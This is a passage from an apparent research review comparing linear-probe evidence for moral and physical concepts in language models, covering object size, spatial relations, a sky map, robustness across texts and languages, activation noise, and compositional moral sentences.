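Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the activations of moral sentences in the 7B model without using the foundation labels. At the best layer, the match between these groups and the foundations was only 0.032, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The probes can still be accurate because they use any direction along which care sentences differ from neutral ones. Clustering groups the moral sentences by whatever differs most among them, which could be their setting, their length or who takes part.

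### Sizes and other properties of objects

Work on the geometry of physical knowledge goes back to models that are now very old. *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons* (Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) trained a probe to decide from the vectors of two words which object was larger, heavier, stronger, more rigid or faster, or whether the two were about equal. With vectors from GloVe, ELMo and BERT, the probe was 75 to 78 per cent accurate, compared with 64 per cent for a baseline that used only how often each word had been the larger or smaller one in training.

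Their probes put all the objects in a consistent order. One ordering by size ran from eye through chair, child, horse, door, house and train to room and sun. Consistency alone is not surprising, because a linear probe that compares A with B computes

w · (A − B) = w · A − w · B

which amounts to giving each object a score and comparing the scores. Contradictions such as A > B > C > A are then impossible. What the design doesn't guarantee is that the order is right for unfamiliar objects. On a second set of size comparisons, in which only about a third of the words had appeared in training, the probes were 88 to 91 per cent accurate. Unlike the foundations, then, size has a direction whose order anyone can check with a tape measure.

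In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) covered many more properties. They trained linear probes for 278 attributes of 1,854 kinds of object, such as whether a thing is green, tastes sweet or is dangerous. They also predicted people's ratings of 155 objects on 65 dimensions of experience, such as brightness and pain. Their score for the attributes combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, then subtracts the score expected by chance. The inputs came from language models, word vectors and image models that had processed photographs of the objects.

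| Representation | Attribute score (higher is better) | Error on ratings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Image model with random weights | 15.4 | 1.43 |
| GloVe word vectors | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| Swin-V2, trained on images without labels | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2B, trained on text only | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| SigLIP, trained on images with captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |

Gemma, which had processed no images, does about as well as the best image model and clearly better than GloVe. This is evidence against the strict view that language models store physical knowledge as one fixed vector per word. When a probe for "is green" works on both a model trained on photographs and one trained on sentences, the property is also unlikely to be a quirk of language. Moral probes lack this kind of confirmation, and it is hard to see what could replace the photographs for "is unfair".

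However, the attribute probes may detect a broad category instead of the attribute itself. Nearly everything that tastes good is food, for example, so a probe for "tastes good" may only detect food. Oneata and colleagues found that probes did better on attributes that line up with a broad category, with a correlation of 0.54 for Gemma and similar values for most other models. A probe for sanctity could likewise succeed by detecting religion and bodily fluids. Using GPT-4o to label the attributes may also favour models trained on text. In a check on ten attributes, GPT-4o reproduced 94 to 100 per cent of the positive labels people had given.

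### Spatial relations

Tehenan and colleagues could read spatial relations almost perfectly from sentences that stated them. They then tested whether the directions for these relations behave like directions in physical space, where "below" is the reverse of "above", and "above and to the left" is the sum of "above" and "left". They compared the directions at layer 24 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both in the full activation space and after projecting them onto their first three principal components. A perfect match would score 1.

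| Check | Cosine, full space | Cosine, three components |
|---|---|---|
| Left is the reverse of right | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Above is the reverse of below | 0.447 | 0.978 |
| In front is the reverse of behind | 0.113 | 0.995 |
| Diagonals are sums of their parts (average of four) | 0.395 | 0.993 |

The spatial geometry is nearly perfect after projection, but in the full space only left and right come close to being opposites. Projection can make any set of directions look more orderly, because it keeps the few dimensions in which they differ most and discards the rest, including much that is specific to one phrase. Projecting Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions onto their first component alone would make them coincide, although they are 75 degrees apart. The fair comparison with the moral cosines is therefore the full-space column, where the spatial directions are much less orderly. Repeating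 the projection with shuffled relation labels would show how much of the order comes from the procedure.

The positions of individual objects fit the same frame fairly well. When a sentence placed its first object above another, the average activation for that object had a cosine of 0.97 with the direction for "above" in the reduced space. Grouping the objects by position without labels recovered the stated relation for 77.5 per cent of them. A similar test worked far less well for moral foundations, but the spatial sentences varied in little except the objects and the relation, so position was bound to be one of the main differences between them.

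### A map of the night sky

The most detailed geometric result concerns positions that nobody stated in the prompt. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects, namely 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. Each name went into 25 phrases about nearness, such as "the closest constellation to X is". At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the first eight principal components of the activations to the object's place on a sphere of radius one:

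(x, y, z) = (cos δ cos α, cos δ sin α, sin δ)

Here α is the angle around the sky and δ is the angle above or below the celestial equator. Each object's position was predicted from a fit to all the others. In six of the seven models, the best layers had an R² of 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A random guess would typically be off by 90 degrees.

The activations fit a sphere rather than a flat star chart, though a chart would be a simpler explanation. Stars at α = 1° and α = 359° are next to each other in the sky but at opposite edges of a chart. If the model encoded a chart, distances between activations should reflect this jump in α. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested for this and found that the contribution of α was zero or negative. They also found no consistent link with the stars' distances from Earth, which a three-dimensional map of space would include.

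The map is coarse, however. A constellation typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so an error of 12 to 21 degrees is roughly what we would expect if the model only placed each star in the right constellation. Leaving out one object at a time is also a lenient test, because when Betelgeuse is missing, its constellation Orion and its neighbour Rigel are still in the data. Leaving out a whole region of the sky, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries, would be a harder test. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether the sphere comes from how often the names of neighbouring objects occur together, which is how Karkada and colleagues explain simpler shapes.

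The model without a clear map, gpt-oss-120b, could still give the coordinates of more than 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree when asked directly, so a weak geometric signal is poor evidence of missing knowledge. The signal also depended heavily on the prompt. With general phrases such as "X was named after", the sphere disappeared from the first eight components in the models that had shown it. Reblitz-Richardson clustered plain statements, without asking the model which moral concern was at stake. Including that question in the prompts might make the moral foundations easier to detect, as questions about nearness did for the map of the sky, and the match of 0.032 could then rise considerably.

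### Concepts that need more than one direction

A position on a sphere is described by three coordinates, so no single direction can capture it. A linear probe can still recover all three, even though the positions lie on a curved surface. Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe another curved encoding, in which a model represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position on a curve and uses that position to determine where to break the line. A single direction would only roughly approximate the count.

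Some concepts seem to have several directions for a different reason. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked models whether simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals were true. They searched for sets of directions at right angles to one another, each of which made the model accept a false statement when added and reject a true one when removed. They then tested random mixtures of the directions in each set. This table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong when they removed such a mixture:

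| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the larger models, at least five independent directions can change whether the model accepts a fact. The search selected for any direction that changed a "yes" to a "no", so some of the five may act mainly on the answer rather than on how the model represents the facts. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's representation of truth has five parts.

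If moral concepts also occupy several dimensions, comparing one direction per foundation could be misleading. Suppose care and fairness both varied across the same plane. The probe for care might yield one direction in that plane and the probe for fairness a perpendicular one. Their cosine would then be 0, even though the two concepts share all their dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that linear probes could miss such structure. Nobody seems to have looked for a curve or a multidimensional region for a moral concept as carefully as Berdnikov and Liokumovich did for the sky. An obvious candidate is the scale of wrongness, which might curve between trivial and grave offences.

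### What the geometry can be checked against

Both kinds of concept are linear in the weak sense that linear probes can read them. The physical results appear to have more structure, with ordered sizes, approximate opposites and a sphere of star positions. But researchers could look for this structure because they already knew what shape to expect. Astronomers have measured where the stars are, so researchers could choose between a sphere and a flat chart, and when a probe misplaces Sirius, the error comes from the model or the probe.

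When the moral foundations fail to form two groups, another possible explanation is that Moral Foundations Theory is wrong. According to the theory, people have several distinct moral concerns, but some moral psychologists think nearly all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm to someone. Yu and colleagues note that studies of people often recover several dimensions but find them correlated, and they take the separate directions they found as support for the view that morality has several parts. The evidence seems too weak for that, because a mean cosine of 0.26 could come from several concerns with something in common or from one concern with harm that shows up in different settings, and neither theory predicts what the cosine should be.

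Constellations, like moral foundations, are human groupings, and different cultures have drawn them differently. A model that failed to group the stars of Orion together could still encode every star's position correctly. In morality, the counterpart of a star's position would be how wrong people judge an act to be, which researchers can measure without assuming any set of foundations. They could ask people how similar pairs of wrongs are, build a map from the answers, and test whether distances between the model's activations match distances on the map. A good match would show that the model encodes the judgments of the people surveyed. Other people might produce a different map, and no instrument would settle which one was correct.

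### A matched experiment

Liga and colleagues' design comes closest to a fair comparison of moral and physical concepts. Their moral pairs use the same sentence templates as their other normative pairs, and the two versions in each pair have the same number of tokens. However, even their descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after steady rain versus one after severe drought, do not test physical facts.

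Physical pairs could fit the same frame. "Stealing the neighbour's bicycle is morally" calls for a word such as "wrong", and "Carrying the anvil upstairs is physically" calls for a word such as "hard". A full experiment would also need the following:

- **Related concepts on both sides.** Six moral concerns should face six physical properties, such as weight, size, hardness, temperature, speed and fragility, instead of an assortment like tense and topic.
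- **An emotional control.** A third set of pairs should be emotionally charged without being moral. Some physical pairs should be alarming and some moral pairs mild, so that emotion doesn't line up with either domain.
- **Separate neutral sentences for each concept.** A shared set would push the mean cosine towards 0.5 in every domain.
- **Similar frequency in the training text.** Ai2 publishes the data behind its OLMo models, so researchers could count how often the key words appear together.
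- **More sentences.** A few hundred pairs per concept, instead of 32, would reduce the error that pulls cosines towards zero.
- **Graded ratings in both domains.** People would rate how wrong each act is and how heavy or hot each object is, and measurements would provide a second check on the physical ratings.
- **A baseline from static word vectors.** The same cosines should be computed from averaged word vectors, with no language model involved.

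The three views predict different results. If models encode moral and physical knowledge alike, the six physical directions should overlap about as much as the six moral ones do, and the order along each direction should match people's ratings about equally well. If both kinds of knowledge are word associations, the static vectors should reproduce most of the cosines in both domains. If moral judgment depends on a general scale of approval, the moral directions should share an axis with the emotional control, but the directions for weight and temperature should not.

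## Robustness to unfamiliar texts, languages and regions

A probe's direction describes a model only on the kinds of text researchers used to find that direction. On other texts, the probe can fail because its cut-off is wrong, because the concept no longer varies along that direction, or because the people who labelled the new texts meant something else by the label. Researchers can correct the cut-off with a few new examples, but they can't resolve a disagreement about what the label means by improving the probe.

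### Missing continents and centuries

In a random split, a probe tested on Lyon has probably trained on Paris, Marseille and Geneva. Barenholtz set a harder task by leaving one continent at a time out of the training data, so the probe had to locate places on a continent it had not trained on. The table gives the median errors in degrees.

| Continent left out | GloVe, latitude / longitude | Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude |
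|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

Llama-2's R² across all five continents was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both in a random split. Pythia and the averaged word vectors did worse, with R² as low as −0.94. A negative R² means the squared errors are larger than those from always guessing the average position.

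That standard is somewhat too strict, because the average includes the missing continent. Without the Americas, the remaining places average roughly 60 degrees east, and a probe with no useful information could only guess somewhere near there. Always guessing the training average would score about −0.7 for longitude, according to a rough calculation from the continents' typical longitudes and their numbers of places. So Llama-2's probe seems to carry almost no information about a missing continent's longitude, but the names don't make its guesses much worse either.

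Some of the error also comes from treating longitude as a straight line. Pythia's median error for Oceania was 181 degrees, although no two places on a globe are more than 180 degrees of longitude apart. Fitting three coordinates on a sphere, as the night-sky study did, would avoid this.

Barenholtz ran the same test on historical figures, leaving out one of five periods at a time. Llama-2's R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to 0.19. Pythia scored 0.11, and the static vectors scored between −0.27 and −0.11. The size of Llama-2's errors depended heavily on which period was missing:

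| Deaths left out | Median error, Llama-2-7B (years) |
|---|---|
| before 1151 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 133 |
| 1386–1599 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 97 |
| after 1814 | 337 |

The errors are largest for the earliest and latest periods, where the probe has to extrapolate beyond its training years. The low error for 1386–1599 is not very impressive, since those years are close to the average for all the other figures. But for the figures of 1600–1814, the probe was off by only 97 years, while always guessing the average would be off by about 300. So Llama-2's activations do seem to place an unfamiliar century between its neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark's test with single missing countries was also easier than the continent test because the neighbouring countries stayed in the training data.

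Physical probes can work well on new examples within a familiar range. Goel and colleagues' size probes did so with mostly new words, and Lepori and colleagues' directions did so with biological impossibilities. The failures on continents therefore mostly reflect difficulty with extrapolation, and are little evidence of how well physical probes work on new examples in general.

### The same moral concerns in another dataset

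Researchers usually test the robustness of moral categories by checking whether a category found in one set of sentences also appears in another. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the six foundation directions in OLMo-2 7B from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of short scenarios that psychologists wrote and checked with survey respondents. For each foundation, the study used the five vignettes that respondents had most often assigned to it. It then compared each new direction with the direction for the same foundation from the original sentences.

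| Foundation | Cosine between the two datasets |
|---|---|
| Liberty | 0.21 |
| Sanctity | 0.20 |
| Care | 0.19 |
| Loyalty | 0.17 |
| Fairness | 0.14 |
| Authority | 0.07 |

Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive values as evidence that the directions are properties of the model rather than of one dataset. The cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions would rarely reach even 0.07, so the two datasets have something in common. The true agreement may be higher, because a direction computed from five vignettes is very noisy, and noise lowers the cosines.

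However, directions for different foundations within the vignettes had a mean cosine of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. The vignettes' "care" direction was therefore typically much closer to their "authority" direction than to the other dataset's "care" direction. Contrasting all the vignettes with the same neutral set inflates cosines, which explains some of this. A more informative test would be whether "care" in one dataset matches "care" in the other better than it matches "authority" in the other. Without that comparison, the small positive cosines between the datasets may reflect moral subject matter in general.

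### Right order, wrong cut-off

Reblitz-Richardson also applied probes trained on plain statements to short stories about moral dilemmas. With their original cut-offs, the probes for authority and loyalty were close to useless. But when the test was only to score a moral story above its matched neutral one, the probe directions for all six foundations were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

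The toy model from the start of this report, with direction (3, 1) and a cut-off of 12.5, shows how both can be true. Suppose that putting the same content into a story shrinks every activation to 60 per cent of its original size.

| Sentence | Group | Score as a statement | Score in a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stole the bicycle. | moral | 17 | 10.2 |
| He rode the bicycle. | neutral | 4 | 2.4 |
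| He betrayed his brother. | moral | 18 | 10.8 |
| He phoned his brother. | neutral | 11 | 6.6 |

In the stories, all four scores are below 12.5, so the probe labels them all neutral. Reblitz-Richardson measured this kind of failure with Youden's J, the share of moral texts that the probe flags minus the share of neutral texts it flags. J is 0 in this example, and it was below 0.2 for authority and loyalty in the actual study. But each moral sentence still scores higher than its neutral partner, and lowering the cut-off to 7.5 would make the probe classify all four correctly again. The real stories had smaller activations than the plain statements, which fits this explanation.

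Ranking matched pairs is an easy test, though. Suppose that something about the story of the brothers adds 8 to both of its scores, making them 18.8 and 14.6. The probe still ranks that pair correctly, but the harmless phone call (14.6) now scores higher than the stolen bicycle (10.2), so no single cut-off can separate moral from neutral texts. Anyone using a probe to monitor conversations would have this problem, because real texts don't come with neutral partners. It may also partly explain why Yu and colleagues' moral directions did so poorly on unmatched Reddit posts.

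The same language model wrote both the statements and the stories, so this test changed the style of the text but not its author. Stories written by people might shift the scores in less regular ways.

### From one ethical theory to another

A probe for moral verdicts might work on questions about duty and fail on questions about justice. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, tested this by training a probe on each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark and trying it on the other four. They used six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes were 84 to 95 per cent accurate on the part they were trained on. A probe trained on duties was 67 per cent accurate on virtues, while one trained on commonsense morality was 51 per cent accurate on justice, which is about chance.

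The five parts do not all require a judgment of good or bad, which weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the models have no single scale of good and bad. In the virtue part, the question is whether a behaviour reflects a given trait, so "yes" is the right answer for a cruel act paired with the word "cruel". In the well-being part, the label records whether the more pleasant of two situations came first. A probe that measured goodness perfectly would score near chance on both. The failure to transfer from commonsense morality to justice is harder to dismiss, since both parts require something like a judgment of approval, though one prompt uses the words "morally acceptable" and the other "just".

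In further tests by Xu and colleagues, the probes' predictions for original and reworded scenarios with the same meaning correlated only weakly, which suggests that wording matters a lot. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred answer A or answer B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes may therefore have picked up the question template or the letter the model was about to answer with, as well as the moral content. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but still regard the uneven pattern of transfer as sound.

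Results from Ying and colleagues make the pattern look less like a fact about morality. In the same model, their probes for plain facts also worked on ethical statements from the same benchmark, but every item in their study was a statement to be judged true or false. Probes probably transfer well when the task keeps the same form. The alternative, that moral verdicts are closer to facts about the world than to other moral verdicts, would be odd.

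Xu and colleagues also found that the probes stayed confident on parts of the benchmark where they were often wrong, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy that could exceed 40 percentage points. They suggest that a scenario may activate the patterns of several theories at once. There is a simpler explanation, which is that a logistic probe computes its confidence from the distance between an activation and the cut-off:

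P(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

An activation unlike any in the training data can be far from the cut-off, and the probe will then give a probability close to 0 or 1. This would happen with an unfamiliar physical text too. A high probability from a moral probe therefore doesn't show that the text resembles its training texts.

### Questions about rules and questions about outcomes

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) shows the effect of templates most clearly. Shi tested whether a model's activations distinguish moral questions that appeal to a rule from those that appeal to outcomes. The rule questions began with wording such as "Given the social rule that", and the outcome questions with wording such as "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". A probe on layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct told them apart perfectly on new scenarios with the same templates. Shi then wrote 32 questions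 by hand that avoided the template phrasings.

| Classifier | Accuracy, same templates | Accuracy, rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made list of keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Counts of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Counts including word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Probe on activations | 1.000 | 0.594 |

An accuracy of 0.594 means 19 correct answers out of 32, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The keyword list got 24 right. Shi reports that the probe beat the better word-count classifier by 0.156, but that is its lead over the worse one. It beat the better one by 0.094, or three questions. With so few questions, neither the probe's lead over word counts nor its deficit against the keyword list is reliable.

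Shi also trained the probe on three of the four sources of scenarios and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy was 0.90 to 1.00 on three sources, but only 0.517 on the duties part of ETHICS. In that part, both kinds of question begin with "Given that" and an excuse, so the opening words don't indicate the answer. The probe thus seems to transfer to sources that share the template.

This is strong evidence that a perfect score on familiar templates can mean very little. It is much weaker evidence about moral knowledge, because the probe was trained to identify how a question was framed, not whether an act is wrong. A probe for physical commonsense trained on two templates, such as "Given its weight" and "Considering its size", might fail in the same way.

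### English and Chinese

A change of language removes nearly all the surface wording at once, so a probe that survives it must rely on something more general. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, trained moral probes in English and in Chinese on a Llama-3.1 model. They divided each of the five original foundations into a virtue and a vice, and each probe had to pick out one of the resulting ten categories. To compare the languages, they subtracted the accuracy of the Chinese probe on English sentences from that of the English probe on Chinese sentences:

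δ = accuracy(English → Chinese) − accuracy(Chinese → English)

| Category | δ | Which probe transferred better |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity, virtue | +0.30 | English |
| Authority, virtue | +0.22 | English |
| Care | −0.28 | Chinese |
| Loyalty, vice (betrayal) | −0.29 | Chinese |

For four other categories, δ was smaller than 0.06 in either direction. Both probes transferred well for violations of sanctity, but both transferred badly for cheating, loyalty and subversion, so a small δ does not by itself indicate good transfer. Moral probes therefore sometimes transfer between languages, but their success depends heavily on the category.

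Hu and colleagues attribute the differences to culture. They suggest, for example, that the Chinese idea of care is broader because it includes the Confucian virtue of *ren*, or benevolence. This may be right, but the Chinese sentences weren't translations of the English ones. A language model wrote each set around the entries in a separate moral dictionary, and the two dictionaries sometimes classify similar behaviour differently. The Chinese one lists an official's refusal of bribes under loyalty, though an English speaker would probably expect it under fairness. It also lists public protest as a vice against authority. A probe that recognised fairness perfectly in both languages would be marked wrong on the bribery sentence.

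The Chinese set was also much larger, with 11,014 sentences compared with 4,208 in the English set. More training data might help the Chinese probes transfer, but it can't explain why the English probes did better on sanctity and authority. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy, so a probe could fail just because activations for Chinese and English text differ in size or position, as they did for stories and statements. Measuring how well each probe ranks the other language's sentences would test this.

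Translating the same sentences into both languages would separate the effect of language from the effect of content. Adding sentences about weight and size would then show whether performance drops more for moral probes than for physical ones.

### Noise and the size of activations

Another way to test robustness is to leave the texts alone and disturb the activations. Reblitz-Richardson trained moral probes on clean activations from OLMo-2 1B, then added random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the test activations. The "critical noise" is the smallest tested σ at which a probe's accuracy falls below 60 per cent. If ε is the noise, the probe's score becomes

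w · (h + ε) = w · h + w · ε

and the last term has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. In the toy model, ‖w‖ is about 3.2. With σ at 1, "He phoned his brother", which is 1.5 below the cut-off, would wrongly cross it about a third of the time.

At training step 36,000, probes on the model's late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as probes on its early layers. Much of this gap comes from the scale of the activations, because a typical entry grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 0.3 is therefore more than twice the size of the signal in an early layer and less than a third of it in a late one. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, the ratio fell to about two. Even the remaining gap may not mean that late layers encode morality more robustly, because rescaling doesn't equalise how the activations spread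 out in different directions.

Rescaling also removed an apparent decline in the robustness of the moral encoding during training. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, but after rescaling it hardly changed (13.8 and 15.0). In the later study of the six foundations, Reblitz-Richardson found that probes on OLMo-2 1B tolerated 2.3 times as much noise as those on OLMoE, but only 1.2 times as much after rescaling. Probes on the larger OLMo-2 7B tolerated about twice as much noise as those on the 1B model. That comparison used raw noise, and the test of the 7B model allowed higher noise levels, so it may not show greater robustness either.

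One difference remained after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson took an early copy of OLMo-2 1B and trained it further on one of three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or writing by Darwin. The moral probes reached 74 to 75 per cent accuracy on all three models. After rescaling, critical noise was 1.37 for the model trained on repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between that model and the one trained on stories barely excluded zero. If the result holds up, training a model on repeated moral statements makes its moral encoding slightly more fragile, which measuring probe accuracy alone would miss.

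Tolerance to noise doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on unfamiliar texts. Random noise pushes each activation in a different direction, whereas a change of style or language can push all of them the same way. A probe could withstand a good deal of noise and still have its cut-off in the wrong place for every story in the new style or language.

### Whether moral probes are less robust

The worst scores in this section are for physical knowledge, but they don't show that moral probes are more robust, because predicting a longitude that no training place had is harder than recognising betrayal in a new story. A comparable moral test would train a probe to rate minor wrongs, such as queue-jumping and shoplifting, then test it on torture and murder using the same scale. The physical version would train a probe on objects ranging from a feather to a bicycle and test it on lorries and ships.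 If both probes put the items in the right order but underestimated the extremes, moral and physical knowledge would have the same weakness.

The difference in robustness seems small when the moral and physical tasks are more alike. Lepori and colleagues' directions for possible events and Reblitz-Richardson's directions for moral concerns both ranked matched pairs well in texts unlike those they were derived from. Moral verdict probes also carry over between different sentence constructions. Moral probes look much worse on unmatched Reddit posts and on differently worded benchmark questions, but the physical probes described here have not been tested under equally demanding conditions. The evidence on social pressure is also inconclusive, because baseline performance on that study's moral questions was at chance.

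Moral probes can also fail because words such as "disloyal" and "unjust" may change meaning across texts and languages. By contrast, "heavy" means much the same in a physics textbook, a novel and a Chinese news report, and people can settle any dispute by weighing the object. If an English loyalty probe doesn't classify a Chinese sentence about an official who turns down a bribe as an example of loyalty, the model may have missed the concept, or the English and Chinese words for loyalty may cover different cases. More varied training texts would help with the first problem, but the second requires someone to decide which meaning the probe should follow.

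## How concepts combine in a sentence

Lying is usually wrong, but most people would forgive a lie told to protect a child. A model that judges both cases correctly has to combine the lie with its motive. Researchers call this ability compositionality, but they also use the word for a stronger, structural property, in which the model builds its representation of a whole phrase from its representations of the parts. A model could have the ability without the structural property, for example if it learned "killing time" as a single harmless phrase and never used its representation of killing.

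### Motives, targets and consequences

Reblitz-Richardson's compositional moral pairs test the ability to combine concepts in a sentence. The 200 pairs follow four constructions, and the sentences in each pair differ by one or two words that are fairly mild on their own.

| Construction | Example | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 0.64 |
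| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
| Role reversal | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

A classifier that has seen "humiliate" in training can use the word itself as a clue. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained the probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the key words. In the fully trained OLMo-2 1B, accuracy on the held-out construction averaged 0.848 and never fell below 0.80. The average was nearly as high as the 0.858 the probe reached on new pairs from familiar constructions, while a classifier that used only the words reached 0.598. Accuracy on held-out constructions rose early, from 0.55 before training to 0.78 by step 5,000.

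So the probe wasn't relying on remembered words, but it might have scored unfamiliar words by how pleasant they are, since "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all more pleasant than their alternatives. The bread example makes this less likely. "Hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy" but belongs to the good deed, so a pleasantness score learned from the other constructions would tend to get such pairs backwards. A score based on association with need and help might still work, and static word vectors could capture that association, but Reblitz-Richardson compared the probe only with word counts. The labels are also rather loose, because giving bread to a wealthy stranger is odd rather than immoral.

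Reblitz-Richardson treats role reversal as the decisive case because a words-only baseline scores lowest there, while the probe still reaches 0.81 without having been trained on that construction. But neither of the paper's two sample pairs reverses roles. One changes "innocent" to "guilty" and the other changes "protect" to "expose", so the result is little evidence that the model encodes who did what to whom.

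A stricter test would cross two words, so that neither reveals the verdict:

| | ... the innocent prisoner | ... the guilty prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| The judge freed ... | right | wrong |
| The judge jailed ... | wrong | right |

Suppose a classifier scores each word and adds up the scores. The two right decisions together contain exactly the same words as the two wrong ones, so the two pairs have the same combined score. No cut-off can therefore have both right decisions above it and both wrong ones below it. A linear probe on averaged word vectors fails for the same reason, so a probe that succeeded would have to use something the model had computed from the combination of words.

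### Properties and the actions they permit

Physical reasoning also requires combining concepts. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar object is rigid and pointed can infer that it will pierce cloth. Psychologists call an action that an object permits an *affordance*. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) trained classifiers on GloVe and BERT to judge whether objects, properties and actions go together. They scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the true matches and makes few false ones.

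| Link | Random guessing | GloVe | BERT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property (boats require fuel) | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Object and action (boats can be driven) | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Action and property (things that can be driven require fuel) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

BERT did well on the links that involve an object, but GloVe was almost as good at matching objects with actions, which writers often mention together. The link between actions and properties was much harder. Forbes and colleagues suggest that people rarely write such links down because they are too obvious, and that inferring them takes several steps of reasoning.

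The gap between BERT and the human expert depends on how the scores are averaged. BERT is close to the expert in the table, which pools all the answers. But when Forbes and colleagues scored each property separately and then averaged the scores, the expert got 0.67 and BERT got 0.25. The expert judged only 50 items per task, so the human figures are rough.

BERT is also very old, and Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, tested 15 newer models with a version of twenty questions. A model sees eight possible actions and has to work out which one a hidden object permits. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, but it is never told what the object is. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9 per cent of its games, while people won 64.2 per cent. When Jiang and colleagues named the object and asked for the action, models were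 right 55 to 76 per cent of the time.

Part of the difference must come from poor questions, since the models don't need to ask any when the object is named. Their questions hardly narrowed the options after the first five or so. But the pattern of failures suggests that combining properties is also hard in itself. Models won about half of the games in which a single property determines the answer, such as whether the object conducts heat (55.2 per cent) or lets light through (51.4 per cent). They won only 3.8 per cent of the games about sinking in water, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Whether an object sinks depends on its material, whether it is hollow and whether it absorbs water.

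Jiang and colleagues also gave the models written rules about which properties an action requires. Success rose by an average of 17.7 points in games where a rule covered the right action, but fell by 25 points in games where no rule did. The rise might mean that the models knew the facts but had not connected them, as Forbes and colleagues would expect. The fall suggests another explanation, that the models may have favored an option just because a rule covered it. Stronger models are now available, so the gap with people may have narrowed.

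Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, designed problems in which word associations suggest the wrong answer. The right object, such as a saucepan, is unrelated to the tool people normally use, and a model has to choose it for its weight, solidity and flatness. These problems are the physical equivalent of the case of the locksmith who breaks into a burning house to rescue a child.

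All these physical tests score either answers or classifiers trained for the task, so their results aren't comparable to the moral probe's 0.848. Lepori and colleagues' directions for possible events are a better match because they also come from activations and passed a real role-reversal test, the one with the teacher and the laptop.

### Whether a dilemma is the sum of its parts

To test for compositional structure, Reblitz-Richardson used 20 dilemmas, like that of the nurse with the unapproved painkiller, for each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations, and matched each dilemma with a neutral sentence. The projection score S is the share of a dilemma's direction that lies in the plane of its two foundations' directions. If the dilemma direction has cosines *a* and *b* with the two foundations, and the foundations have a cosine of *c* with each other, the score is

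S = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

The subtracted term and the denominator correct for what the two foundations have in common. For example, S is 0.12 when *a* and *b* are both 0.27 and *c* is 0.26.

| Model | Dilemma's own two foundations | Two foundations not in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.118 | 0.045 |

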